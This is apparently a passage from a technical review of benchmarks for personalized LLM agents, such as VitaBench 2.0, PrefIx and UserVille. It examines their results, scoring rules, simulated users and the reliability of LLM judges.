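Every task also has its own database of about 50 entries, such as shops, hotels or trains. Many are decoys that fit the wording of the request but violate one of the user's preferences. The model that generated the decoys was told to make them more tempting than the right answer, for example with famous brands and high ratings. Guessing therefore rarely works. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), four models that had no information about the user succeeded on only 5.5% to 8.7% of tasks.

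A user's preferences change 48 times on average, with 36 additions, 7.5 deletions and 4.8 modifications. The agent only has to learn something new for three quarters of these changes, but the other 12 or so require it to drop or revise something it had already learned.

### One preference over several tasks

One of the users is a teacher in Leshan, Sichuan, who likes fruit tea. Suppose this preference first appears in a few orders, each with half sugar and no ice. If she then asks for a drink without saying which, the agent should order fruit tea the same way.

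In April 2026, her preference changes. She orders a mango drink, remarks that fruit teas are getting sweeter and that only watermelon still tastes refreshing, and tells the assistant to prioritize watermelon in future. The next day she orders a watermelon tea. On the next task, the agent should choose watermelon but keep the half sugar and no ice, which she hasn't changed. An agent that relied on her most frequent past order could easily get this wrong.

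If she loses interest in fruit tea, as she later does with sushi and mahjong, the agent should stop choosing it when she doesn't specify a drink. But losing interest doesn't necessarily mean she dislikes it. If she asks for a fruit tea, the agent should order one, and watermelon with half sugar is still the best guess.

Some preference changes are not recorded directly. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a user who wants lighter meals while ill and one whose pregnancy-related preferences end after the pregnancy. The agent has to infer from the circumstances that the old preference has expired. This is realistic, but it makes the correct answer less certain, since someone who ate lighter meals for a month may decide to continue.

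### Three ways of giving the agent its history

Chen and colleagues tested each model under three conditions:

- Full context. The prompt contains the user's entire history so far.
- Self-managed memory. After each batch of records, the model rewrites its own summary of the user, which can be up to 4,096 tokens long. During the task, it has only this summary.
- Retrieval by similarity. A program cuts the records into pieces of 512 tokens and gives the agent up to eight pieces that are closest in meaning to the request.

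Eight pieces of 512 tokens also make 4,096, so the two kinds of memory have the same maximum size.

Retrieval can return outdated preferences. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who gave up spicy food in March 2027. When she asked for a dessert that September, the search returned a spicy Sichuan order from 2023, whereas the self-managed summary recorded that she had stopped eating spicy food.

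### How the judge scores a task

The dessert order also shows how scoring works. She asks for a bowl of Cantonese tong sui, a sweet soup, at room temperature and delivered to her home. Four of the rubric's seven items cover what she asked for (the style, the temperature, the address and exactly one bowl). The agent has to get the other three from her history. The soup must contain durian, and the shop must deliver within 30 minutes and have a rating of at least 4.3.

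In one task, two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and charging 26 yuan, the other rated 4.0 and charging 24. With full context or self-managed memory, the agent chose the first shop. With retrieval, it got records of the user's love of durian but not of her minimum rating, and it ordered from the second shop. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and marks each rubric item as met or not met. The retrieval agent met six of the seven items but scored 0.

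### Results

These are the results for six of the models, all with reasoning switched on. The mean is the average success rate over four runs.

| Model | Full context, mean | Full context, pass^4 | Own memory, mean | Own memory, pass^4 | Retrieval, mean | Retrieval, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.503 | 0.337 | 0.454 | 0.259 | 0.430 | 0.299 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.474 | 0.270 | 0.428 | 0.225 | 0.339 | 0.205 |
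| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.472 | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.255 | 0.430 | 0.271 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 0.226 | 0.421 | 0.204 | 0.410 | 0.236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.378 | 0.138 | 0.320 | 0.109 |
| o4-mini | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.270 | 0.073 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best. With full context, it succeeded at least once on 66.4% of tasks and every time on 33.7%, so on about a third of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's mean score from 0.456 to 0.472 but lowered Kimi K2.6's from 0.378 to 0.293.

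Chen and colleagues write that most models did worse with memory than with full context. Their table supports this for retrieval, which lowered the mean score in 17 of 27 configurations (some models appear twice, with and without reasoning). But self-managed memory lowered it in 13 and raised it in 14. The effect depended on how strong the model was. Of the nine configurations that scored above 0.4 with full context, eight did worse with self-managed memory and all nine did worse with retrieval. Many weaker models improved, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0.140 to 0.231 with self-managed memory. A short summary probably helps a model that can't keep track of a long history, but leaves out details a stronger model could have used.

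Self-managed memory had the higher mean in 23 of the 27 configurations, but retrieval was more consistent, with the higher pass^4 in 25. This may be because retrieval returns the same records every time, so an agent tends to get a task right in every run or in none. A model that writes its own summary might keep a detail in one run and drop it in the next.

Success also tended to fall over the first ten tasks in a user's series. Chen and colleagues attribute this to longer histories and accumulating memory errors, but the tasks come in a fixed order, so the later ones may be harder. The main results also don't separate tasks that depend on a changed preference from tasks that depend on a stable one, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from preference change, the benchmark's most distinctive feature.

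The leaderboard on the *VitaBench 2.0* project page dates from May 2026. Two later papers tested other models on 771 of the benchmark's tasks. Hu and colleagues let agents search a store of the user's preferences. Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded on 26.9% of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 22.8%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20.9% and Gemma 4-26B on 17.5%. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the full history, and Qwen3.5-397B succeeded on 33.8% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 31.2%. None of these is a leading model of late 2026. The scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard, partly because *HabitusMem* used a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as simulated user and judge.

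### When the history isn't enough

Some VitaBench 2.0 tasks are "proactive", meaning the agent needs a fact that neither the request nor the history contains. In one of them, the user drinks strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. He asks for a coffee to keep him alert in a meeting on the 26th, without giving the time. The agent should notice that the right coffee depends on the time and ask him when the meeting is.

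Claude models averaged 27.4% on proactive tasks, compared with 46.0% for what Chen and colleagues call personalization. The corresponding averages were 27.8% and 44.1% for DeepSeek models, and 19.3% and 36.4% for GLM models. For all three families, the personalization figure equals the average score on the whole benchmark, so it seems to include the proactive tasks. If so, the gap between proactive and ordinary tasks is larger than the difference between these figures.

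The set-up may contribute to the low scores. The agent is instructed to resolve vague requests from memory where possible and to avoid excessive questions. The simulated user answers questions about preferences with phrases like "whatever" or "you decide", except where a proactive task supplies an answer. An agent that follows its instructions and gets a few of these replies has little reason to keep asking. On the other hand, the expected outcome in the coffee example requires only that the agent deliver a low-caffeine coffee to the user's workplace, so an agent that guessed correctly would apparently pass without asking, whereas it would fail in AppWorld-UL.

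### Agents that already know the preferences

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the correct preferences supplied, to separate how well agents find preferences from how well they use them. The DeepSeek models averaged 52.7%, the Claude models 51.2% and the Seed models 49.3%. If these averages cover the same models as the main results, supplying the correct preferences added about 5 points for Claude and 9 for DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, also with modest results. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 31.2% with the full history to 38.4% with the correct profile, while Qwen3.5-397B fell slightly, from 33.8% to 33.3%.

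So even the best models fail about half the tasks when they are given the user's relevant preferences. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are poor at using preferences they know. A user has about 41 preferences, and the agent has to notice which ones bear on a dessert order and apply them all. To support their conclusion, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the failures of two DeepSeek models, and most of the errors concerned preferences. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user. But these errors include failures to infer a preference from the history, so the analysis evidently covers the ordinary test. It can't explain why agents fail when they are given the right preferences.

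Another possible cause is ordinary mistakes in searching the database, comparing options or placing the order. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the tool use simple, and their analysis found fewer tool errors in the stronger DeepSeek model. But all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small error rates, as it does for tool calls with several parameters, so an agent could be quite good at applying each preference and still fail half the tasks. For example, an agent with a 91% chance of meeting each of seven rubric items, independently of the others, passes only about 52% of tasks, which is close to the scores in this test.

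A list of preferences also leaves out some things an agent needs. On proactive tasks, the agent can learn from the list that the right coffee depends on the time of day, but not when the meeting is. Lu and colleagues suggest that a profile may lack exact transaction details that the full history contains, such as a product variant or an address. This would explain why the correct profile didn't help Qwen3.5-397B.

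The rubrics may also be too strict. The Jinzhou user's profile lists durian as something she likes, but the rubric requires the agent to choose it. Many people who like durian would sometimes be happy with a mango soup. An agent that knew her preferences perfectly but chose mango from a highly rated shop would still score 0. The minimum rating is a better requirement, because her preference is itself a threshold.

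A further concern is that GPT-4.1 both played the user and scored the result. As the user, it has no access to the preferences and accepts any recommendation that meets the explicit conditions in the request. When the agent with self-managed memory offered the Jinzhou user three shops, she told it to pick any of them. An agent can therefore get approval for an order that a real customer would have objected to and that then fails the rubric. If GPT-4.1, as the user, wrongly takes an order as placed, it might also end the conversation and then repeat the mistake when scoring.

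Errors by the judge also add up. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the items that an agent had met, a perfect agent would pass only 87% of tasks with seven items. Such errors could explain part, but not all, of the shortfall in scores near 50%. People could score a sample of the failed conversations to find out how large that part is, and whether the users' preferences justify the rubric items that the agents missed.

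### AdaptArena: choosing the right preference from a profile

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of web agents, separates two of these explanations. It has ten fictional users with twelve preferences each, such as driving over cycling. An AI agent with explicit instructions to follow these preferences produced 120 recorded sessions on copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map service. The requests in the 480 test tasks leave the preference out. For example, a user asks how long it takes to get from one university to another, and the agent should give the driving time. The preferences don't change, so *AdaptArena* tests whether an agent can use past behavior to adapt to a user, but not whether it can keep up with changes. A program checks whether the agent succeeded, which avoids relying on an unreliable judge.

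The table below shows success rates, in percent, for three of the six models. For the second column, a separate system picks two relevant sessions, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, infers the preference from their screenshots.

| Model | No history | Preference inferred from sessions | All twelve preferences given | Only the relevant preference given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7 | 15.6 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
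| GPT-5.4 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 51.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.3 | 10.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 |

The last two columns are the most useful for interpreting VitaBench 2.0. Models lost between 15 and 21 points when they had to find the relevant preference in a list of twelve, which supports the claim that agents are poor at using what they know. The loss might be larger with the 41 preferences of an average VitaBench 2.0 user. Ordinary mistakes also matter. Even with nothing left to find or choose, Gemini 3 Pro failed 17% of tasks and Qwen3-VL-32B failed 59%. Agents got stuck in loops, clicked unsuccessfully or didn't stop when they had finished.

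Having the correct preferences didn't guarantee success in either benchmark, but it helped much more in AdaptArena, where Gemini 3 Pro gained more than 50 points, than in VitaBench 2.0, where the Claude models gained about 5. Much of this difference comes from the starting point. In VitaBench 2.0, strong models read the whole history as text and already worked out many preferences from it. AdaptArena's agents depended on what a small model, GPT-5-nano, inferred from some screenshots. Their search found the right session 72% of the time, but they followed the user's preference in only 22.5% to 29.8% of tasks. Two people who looked at 60 of the sessions identified the preference 86% of the time on average, so the records were clear enough, and a stronger model than GPT-5-nano might do much better.

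Strong agents can evidently use a profile in simple cases. In AdaptArena, where each task depends on only one or two preferences, the best model solved most tasks when it had the user's full profile. The scores of around 50% in VitaBench 2.0 therefore probably reflect, at least in part, how many requirements an agent has to meet at once and how strictly the rubric defines them.

### π-Bench: needs that carry over between sessions

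*π-Bench* (May 2026) tests something closer to office work. It has five fictional users (a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier), each with 20 tasks in a shared set of files. Every request leaves out some "hidden intents" (about five per task), which are requirements such as a file format the user settled on in an earlier session.

The agent may satisfy each hidden intent without being told, ask a focused question about it, or do neither, in which case the simulated user states it. Proactivity is the share of intents that the agent satisfies without being told or asks about. If an agent satisfies two of five intents, asks about one and has to be told the other two, it scores 0.6. A separate completeness score gives the share of checklist items that the finished work meets.

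GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%, with completeness of 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 had proactivity of 65.5% and completeness of 67.6%. Kimi K2.5's completeness was almost as high, at 61.6%, but its proactivity was only 43.1%. Its user had to supply far more of the requirements, a difference that would barely show in a benchmark that scored only the finished work.

π-Bench measured the value of the history by removing all but the last task from groups of two or three connected tasks. Across three models, average proactivity fell by 9.5 points, which shows that agents did use what they had learned in earlier sessions. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points because the simulated user eventually states every requirement that the agent misses. The simulated user in VitaBench 2.0 can't do this because it doesn't know the preferences, so a missed preference there usually means a failed task.

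Differences in scoring explain much of the gap between the two thirds of hidden intents resolved in π-Bench and the Claude models' 27.4% on proactive tasks in VitaBench 2.0. π-Bench gives credit for each intent, while VitaBench 2.0 requires the whole task to be right. An agent with an independent 0.67 probability of resolving each intent would resolve all five in about 13% of tasks. π-Bench also gives an agent the same credit for asking about a file format the user explained last week as for remembering it, whereas iPrefBench would count the question as unnecessary.

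As in VitaBench 2.0, the same model plays the user and grades the agents. Here it is GPT-5.4, which was also one of the agents tested and came first in proactivity. Programs check about a quarter of the checklist items, and GPT-5.4 grades the rest. Experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgments they audited, so gross favoritism in the grading is unlikely. But GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.5 points, and a small bias in how the simulated user reacts to each agent could reverse their order.

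## PrefIx: preferences about how the agent works with the user

VitaBench 2.0 and the other benchmarks discussed so far mostly test whether the user ends up with the right thing, such as the coffee or seat they prefer. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task fixed and varies how the user wants the agent to behave while it works. For example, one simulated user wants to approve every action, while another wants the agent to do the same task without asking any questions.

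### Four categories of preference

PrefIx, released in February 2026, has 14 attributes with two or three settings each, which makes 31 settings in total:

| Category | Attributes | Settings | Example of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and auditability | Showing the choice of tool, the parameters, the sources | 8 | See all parameters with reasons, see only the key ones, or see none |
| Interaction pace and flow | Confirmation, presentation of results, collecting information, resolving ambiguity, order of execution | 11 | Confirm every action, confirm once for a group of actions, or never confirm |
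| Strategy and initiative | Taking the initiative, number of tools tried | 4 | Act once the goal is clear, or wait for an explicit go-ahead |
| Robustness and adaptability | Stopping after a failure, switching tools, retrying, reporting errors | 8 | Retry silently, or report the error and ask before retrying |

Each simulated user has one setting for the whole task, but real preferences often depend on what is at stake. Someone may want to approve a $400 ticket change but not the flight search before it, and PrefIx has no setting for such a person. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not capture the variety of real people, and they leave combinations of preferences for future work.

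### Loosening the tasks

The tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that tests whether models write correct function calls. Its prompts are very specific, so that each task has one correct solution. This leaves an agent little room to work in different ways.

Li and colleagues first removed tasks in which the chosen preferences could not matter. A language model then merged several scripted user messages into one broader instruction for the simulated user. For example, a script in which the user asks for a fare, then a booking, then insurance might become an instruction to get the flight booked and insured, with the wording and pacing left to the simulated user. The broader instruction keeps the goal, the parameters and any necessary order, so the original answer key still applies. They also wrote two new sets of tools, partly to test how agents retry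 after errors.

The instructions for the simulated user partly undo this loosening, which would otherwise let a user who likes a fast pace state the whole task in one message. The general prompt requires every simulated user to reveal one step per turn and never give the full plan.

### A simulated user that hints at its preference

GPT-4.1 plays the user. It receives the task, a description of its setting, some sample behaviors and an instruction never to state the preference. For example, a user who wants no confirmations becomes impatient when the agent asks for one, and a user who wants brief error reports complains about a long diagnosis.

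Some opposite settings start the same way. Users who want all the agent's questions at once and users who want them one at a time are both instructed to leave out details at first. They differ only in how they react to the agent's questions, so the agent can't tell from the opening message which way a user prefers.

Other hints are close to direct instructions. One sample behavior for the user who wants to approve everything is to interrupt with "confirm before continuing", and the user who wants no confirmations may tell the agent to run the whole sequence without stopping. Real people say such things too, but an agent can obey them without inferring any preference.

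### Interaction-as-a-Tool

Agents normally ask for confirmation in ordinary sentences, which a program can't count reliably. Li and colleagues therefore made the agent call a function whenever it tells or asks the user something, an approach they call Interaction-as-a-Tool. Ten of the 13 functions are "narrative" and only inform the user, for example about which tool the agent will use, with what parameters, or why a call failed. The agent uses the other three, for "dialogue control", to ask for confirmation, missing information or a choice between options, and must then wait for the reply.

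Each setting comes with an expected sequence of calls. If a customer wants to change her flight and add a bag, the three confirmation settings give:

- no confirmation: `change_flight`, `add_bag`;
- one confirmation for the group: `Message_confirmation`, `change_flight`, `add_bag`;
- confirmation of each action: `Message_confirmation`, `change_flight`, `Message_confirmation`, `add_bag`.

All three leave the same reservation, but the record of calls now shows how the agent treated the customer.

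Some of the expected sequences don't match the preference they represent. The expected sequence is a single task call both for the user who wants the agent to act on its own initiative and for the user who wants it to wait for a go-ahead. For the user who wants to approve a retry, the expected sequence has the agent report the error and retry without waiting for an answer.

The agents also receive the list of preferences and the sequence that goes with each, so they have to recognize which listed preference fits the user. This is easier than working out an unfamiliar one. An agent that asks a good question in plain text, without the function call, has not followed its instructions for interacting.

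### An accuracy score that ignores extra calls

PrefIx measures task success with a score from BFCL:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\text{agent's calls} \cap \text{reference calls}|}{|\text{reference calls}|}.$$

A call matches if it has the right function and the right parameters. An agent that makes three of four reference calls scores 75%.

Extra calls don't lower an agent's accuracy. An agent that makes all four correct calls and then books a second flight nobody asked for still gets 100%, while τ-bench's comparison of databases would fail it. Accuracy here measures recall but not precision, in the sense used for AppWorld-UL's questions, so any instruction that leads an agent to make more calls can also raise the score. A scorer could penalize extra task calls while still allowing extra confirmations, which some users want.

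### Seven experience scores and an alignment score

LLM judges read each conversation and rate it from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions of user experience:

- initiative timing: whether the agent acts and interrupts at the right moments;
- interaction coherence: whether it avoids repeating or contradicting itself;
- intent alignment drift: whether it keeps to the user's latest goal (a high score means little drift);
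- commitment consistency: whether it does what it said it would;
- interaction efficiency: whether it avoids needless turns;
- user cognitive load trajectory: whether things get clearer for the user as the conversation goes on;
- overall user experience: whether the user would want to use it again.

A separate score, interaction preference alignment, rates how well the agent followed the user's setting. A 3 means it did so on some turns but not others, and a 5 means it did so throughout.

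The judge's prompt includes the user's setting and an instruction to predict the score this user would give. That makes sense, because six confirmations should please one user and annoy another, but it also ties the experience scores to the alignment score. If experience scores improve when an agent follows the user's setting, this may only show that the judge took the setting into account as instructed, so it isn't independent evidence that people are happier with such an agent.

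### What changed with a sample history

Li and colleagues tested four models on 283 samples, only about nine per setting, under two conditions. In the baseline condition, the agent had general instructions and no history. In the adaptation condition, it also had a sample of an earlier conversation in which the user's reactions hinted at the preference, and it was told to infer the preference from that sample.

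| Model | Experience, baseline | Experience, with history | Alignment, baseline | Alignment, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.754 | 4.190 | 3.142 | 4.152 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.569 | 3.703 | 3.429 | 3.983 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.184 | 3.546 | 3.210 | 3.930 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.671 | 3.802 | 3.324 | 3.461 |

The experience scores rose by about 0.27 points on average (7.6%), and the alignment score rose by about 0.61 points, from 3.276 to 3.882 (18.5%). The point gains are easier to interpret than the percentages, which would change if the scale started at 0 instead of 1.

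The gains varied widely between models. Alignment rose by 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash but only 4.1% for Kimi K2. Experience rose by more than 11% for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by less than 4% for the other two. Li and colleagues suggest that models with a stronger baseline had less room to improve. But Gemini 3 Flash had the highest baseline experience score and gained the most. The alignment results fit the suggestion better, since Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest baseline there, but Kimi K2 gained far less than Claude Opus 4.5 despite starting from a lower score.

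Better alignment didn't always improve the user's experience much. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained 0.55 points on alignment but only 0.13 on experience. Across the four models, overall experience and initiative timing improved most, while the agents' ability to keep to the user's goal, which was already good, improved least. Efficiency had the lowest scores in both conditions.

Alignment improved most for transparency preferences in three of the four models, and it also improved a lot for pace preferences. It improved less for preferences about initiative and error handling. Li and colleagues think this is because showing a parameter is a local change, while taking more initiative affects the whole interaction. That is plausible, but the expected sequences could also contribute, because a sequence shared by two opposite settings can't help the agent or the judge tell them apart.

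Task accuracy also rose slightly. It rose most, by 8.3 percentage points on average, for users who wanted the agent to ask for all missing information at once. It fell most for users who wanted the agent to try several tools and compare them. So adapting to a user doesn't generally make an agent worse at the task, although Li and colleagues note that it sometimes does.

### History or better instructions?

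The two conditions also differed in their instructions. The baseline prompt warned the agent that it would lose credit for leaving out an applicable interaction call. The adaptation prompt gave the same warning and added that the agent would also lose credit for making unnecessary interaction calls. It strongly encouraged several calls in one turn and discouraged explanations or questions that weren't followed by a task call.

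This could produce much of the improvement without the agent understanding the user. An agent that tries only to avoid leaving something out will tend to explain and confirm too much, and many of the simulated users want silence. A warning against excess would help with all of those users. Encouraging more calls per turn could also raise the accuracy score, since the score doesn't penalize extra calls.

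The 18.5% is the combined effect of a history and a better prompt. A better test would give both agents the same instructions and vary only the history. It could also give some agents the history of a user with the opposite preference. If the benefit comes from learning about the particular user, those agents should do worse than agents with no history.

### Four judges and the Spearman–Brown formula

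Four language models judged every conversation, and the reported scores average their ratings. A single judge was much less reliable than the average of four, which Li and colleagues take as a justification for using several. Reliability here means the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between conversations. Across the eight scores, it ranged from 0.492 to 0.578 for one judge and from 0.795 to 0.846 for the average of four.

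The second set of figures follows from the first. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives the derivation. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the conversations' true scores and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one judge's random error. The reliability of one judge is

$$R_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

So for one judge the ratio of error variance to true variance, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, is $(1 - R_1)/R_1$. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging $K$ ratings makes this ratio $K$ times smaller. The reliability of the average is then given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

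$$R_K = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1 - R_1}{K R_1}} = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1) R_1}.$$

For four judges with a reliability of 0.5 each, the formula gives $2/2.5 = 0.8$. For the alignment score, where a single judge had a reliability of 0.492, it gives 0.795, which is the published figure. The panel's high reliability therefore results from averaging and adds no evidence about the judges.

The formula also assumes that the judges are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies the formula to a panel of five judges from different companies, says this assumption holds only approximately. In PrefIx, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7, so some pairs agreed considerably more than others.

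### Why averaging can't remove a shared bias

Suppose all four judges are too generous to agents that write confident, tidy summaries. Judge $j$'s rating of conversation $i$ then has three parts:

$$x_{ij} = t_i + b_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the score the conversation deserves, $b_i$ is the error that all the judges share, and $e_{ij}$ is each judge's own error. In the average over judges, $e_{ij}$ shrinks but $b_i$ does not.

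The reliability figure doesn't separate shared error from deserved scores, because anything the judges agree on is counted as signal. Suppose the deserved scores have a variance of 0.6, the shared error 0.4 and each judge's own error 1.0, all independent. The measured reliability is then $1.0/2.0 = 0.5$ for one judge and $1.0/1.25 = 0.8$ for four, about the same as in PrefIx. But the deserved scores account for only $0.6/1.25 = 48\%$ of the variance in the four-judge average. With a thousand judges, the measured reliability would be almost perfect, but the deserved scores would still account for only about 60% of the variance.

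Other studies have found that LLM judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses where the right choice was known. They summarize a panel of $n$ judges by the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

In this formula, $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.21 for a panel of ten judges built from five small open models, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. It was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4. These three were far more accurate than the small models, but they tended to make their mistakes together, even though they came from different companies.

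*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with nine models from seven families. On questions about what a text implies, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three datasets, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

Both studies could measure shared errors because their questions had reference answers. PrefIx has no reference answers for how pleasant a conversation was, so we can't measure shared errors in its panel.

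Li and colleagues also repeated the judging 20 times on five samples and found that each judge's scores varied by about 2% or less on average. This rules out large random swings but not bias, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model, so repeated votes from one model add very little information.

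### Are there really seven dimensions?

The seven experience scores were closely related, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently a set of items moves together) of 0.943. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the dimensions are distinct but belong to one overall quality. A high alpha can also mean that items are redundant, and *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* cites a recommended maximum of 0.90.

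If we treat the seven scores as seven ratings of the same thing, the Spearman–Brown formula converts an alpha of 0.943 to an average correlation of about 0.70 between pairs of dimensions. The dimensions can still differ somewhat, but a gain on all seven is much weaker evidence than seven independent gains would be. One of the seven is an overall rating, which should raise the average correlation.

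### Models judging themselves

Li and colleagues used the same four models as agents and as judges, so one of the four ratings of each conversation came from the model that had been the agent in it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges can favor their own outputs even when scoring against a rubric. The effect was stronger for outputs that a judge recognized as its own, especially on a coding benchmark.

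*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may appear to favor its own answers because they are better, or because it is unsure and chooses a wrong one. To separate these cases from real favoritism, the study compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Uncertainty alone accounted for some of the reported bias.

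In PrefIx, self-preference would distort the ranking of models more than it would distort the measured effect of the history. If a model rates itself 0.4 points too high, its average over four judges rises by 0.1, which is more than the 0.083 gap between the baseline experience scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. But the same 0.1 would appear with and without a history, so it would mostly cancel out when the two conditions are compared. Leaving out each model's rating of itself would be an easy check, since the ratings already exist.

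### The human check

Comparing the judges' scores with human ratings is the most direct way to look for a bias the judges share. Five volunteers rated 20 of the interactions on the same criteria, without seeing the judges' scores. The rank correlation between the volunteers' average rating and the judges' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 across dimensions. It was highest for cognitive load, and it was 0.75 for preference alignment.

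These results are encouraging, particularly for alignment, but they come from only 20 interactions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.75, and roughly 0.10 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.52. A correlation also can't show whether the judges' ratings are too high overall, as GPT-5.1's were when it rated how human-like τ-bench's agent seemed.

The volunteers also read the conversations, in which the users were simulated. They could judge whether an agent kept asking questions of a user who wanted silence, but they didn't have to answer the questions themselves. PrefIx therefore provides fairly good evidence that its judges can recognize whether an agent followed a stated preference, but much less evidence about how satisfied a person with that preference would be.

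### UserVille: training on interaction preferences

PrefIx changes an agent's behavior through its prompt, while *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun et al., 2025) does so through training. In its environment, UserVille, agents either find the functions that need changing in a software project or answer difficult research questions. A language model first makes the requests vague, cutting the average coding request from 194 words to 11, so that the agent has a reason to ask the simulated user for details.

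UserVille has 20 preferences, all about how the agent asks questions. One user wants no questions, another answers only at the beginning, and a third answers only multiple-choice questions. The agent trains on 12 of the preferences, counting "no preference" as one. The other eight are for testing, and include users who want questions in Italian, questions in the data format JSON, questions without commas, and questions with a joke.

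Most of UserVille's preferences can be checked by a simple test, such as whether the agent asked one question at a time. Scores therefore depend much less on a judge's opinion than they do with PrefIx's five-point scales, but UserVille covers a much narrower range of behavior and leaves out error handling and confirmations.

PrefIx gives agents three separate scores. Productivity measures success at the task, proactivity depends on how much effort the agent's questions demand from the user, and personalization measures how well the agent follows the user's preference. Separate scores revealed that GPT-5 was highly productive but did worse on personalization than GPT-4.1.

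Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents, with separate rewards for productivity, proactivity and personalization. The trained agents beat strong baselines, including GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points. When the researchers rewarded only task success, proactivity and personalization gradually got worse during training. Training on all three scores gave slightly lower proactivity and personalization than training on either one alone, but higher productivity.

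The trained agent also learned when to ask. On vague coding requests, the share of tasks in which it asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, while on precise requests it stayed low. How often it asked depended heavily on the reward for questions:

| Reward for questions | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
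| Penalty for questions that take effort | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalty, plus a small bonus for good questions | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalty removed most of the bad questions but also more than half of the good ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the value of the answers the agent no longer gets, which the share of good questions doesn't measure.

### Preferences the agent hadn't trained on

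Personalization also improved on the eight preferences held out from training. In a comparison run without the personalization reward, personalization rose at first and then declined after about 100 training steps. Compliance with the JSON preference fell from about 1.0 to about 0.3.

This is good evidence that the agent learned something more general than 12 separate rules. But the new preferences closely resemble the old ones. Almost all are rules about the form of a question, and leaving out commas may be easy for an agent that has learned to keep questions to one short sentence. The result doesn't show that training on questions would teach an agent how PrefIx's users want it to handle a failed payment.

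Sun and colleagues also tested the same trained agent with other models as the simulated user. They describe the differences as small, which is true of productivity (54.7 to 58.1), but the interaction scores varied more. Proactivity ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 and personalization from 83.3 to 95.9. As in τ-bench, the choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of agent.

To test whether people benefit from the training, a study had 33 participants with programming experience work with three agents on 100 coding tasks each and rate the interactions. The trained 36-billion-parameter agent got an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for a model of the same size without this training and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the tasks, about the same as the untrained model (70%) and far fewer than GPT-5 (85%). Its higher rating than the untrained model's therefore probably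 comes from how it worked with people.

Participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and that it followed their preferences in 67.7%, more than either of the other agents. But some found its questions excessive or too general. It also asked more high-effort questions than the others, although after training it had asked the simulated user almost none. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort a simulated user reports not matching the effort a person feels.

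## PersonaCUABench: the same tasks requested by different people

PrefIx's simulated users differ in one preference at a time. Real users also word their requests differently, and an agent that handles a precise instruction well may do badly with a vague one. To test this, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks fixed and varies who requests them. The benchmark was released in October 2026 and tests computer-use agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing.

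### Tasks and personas

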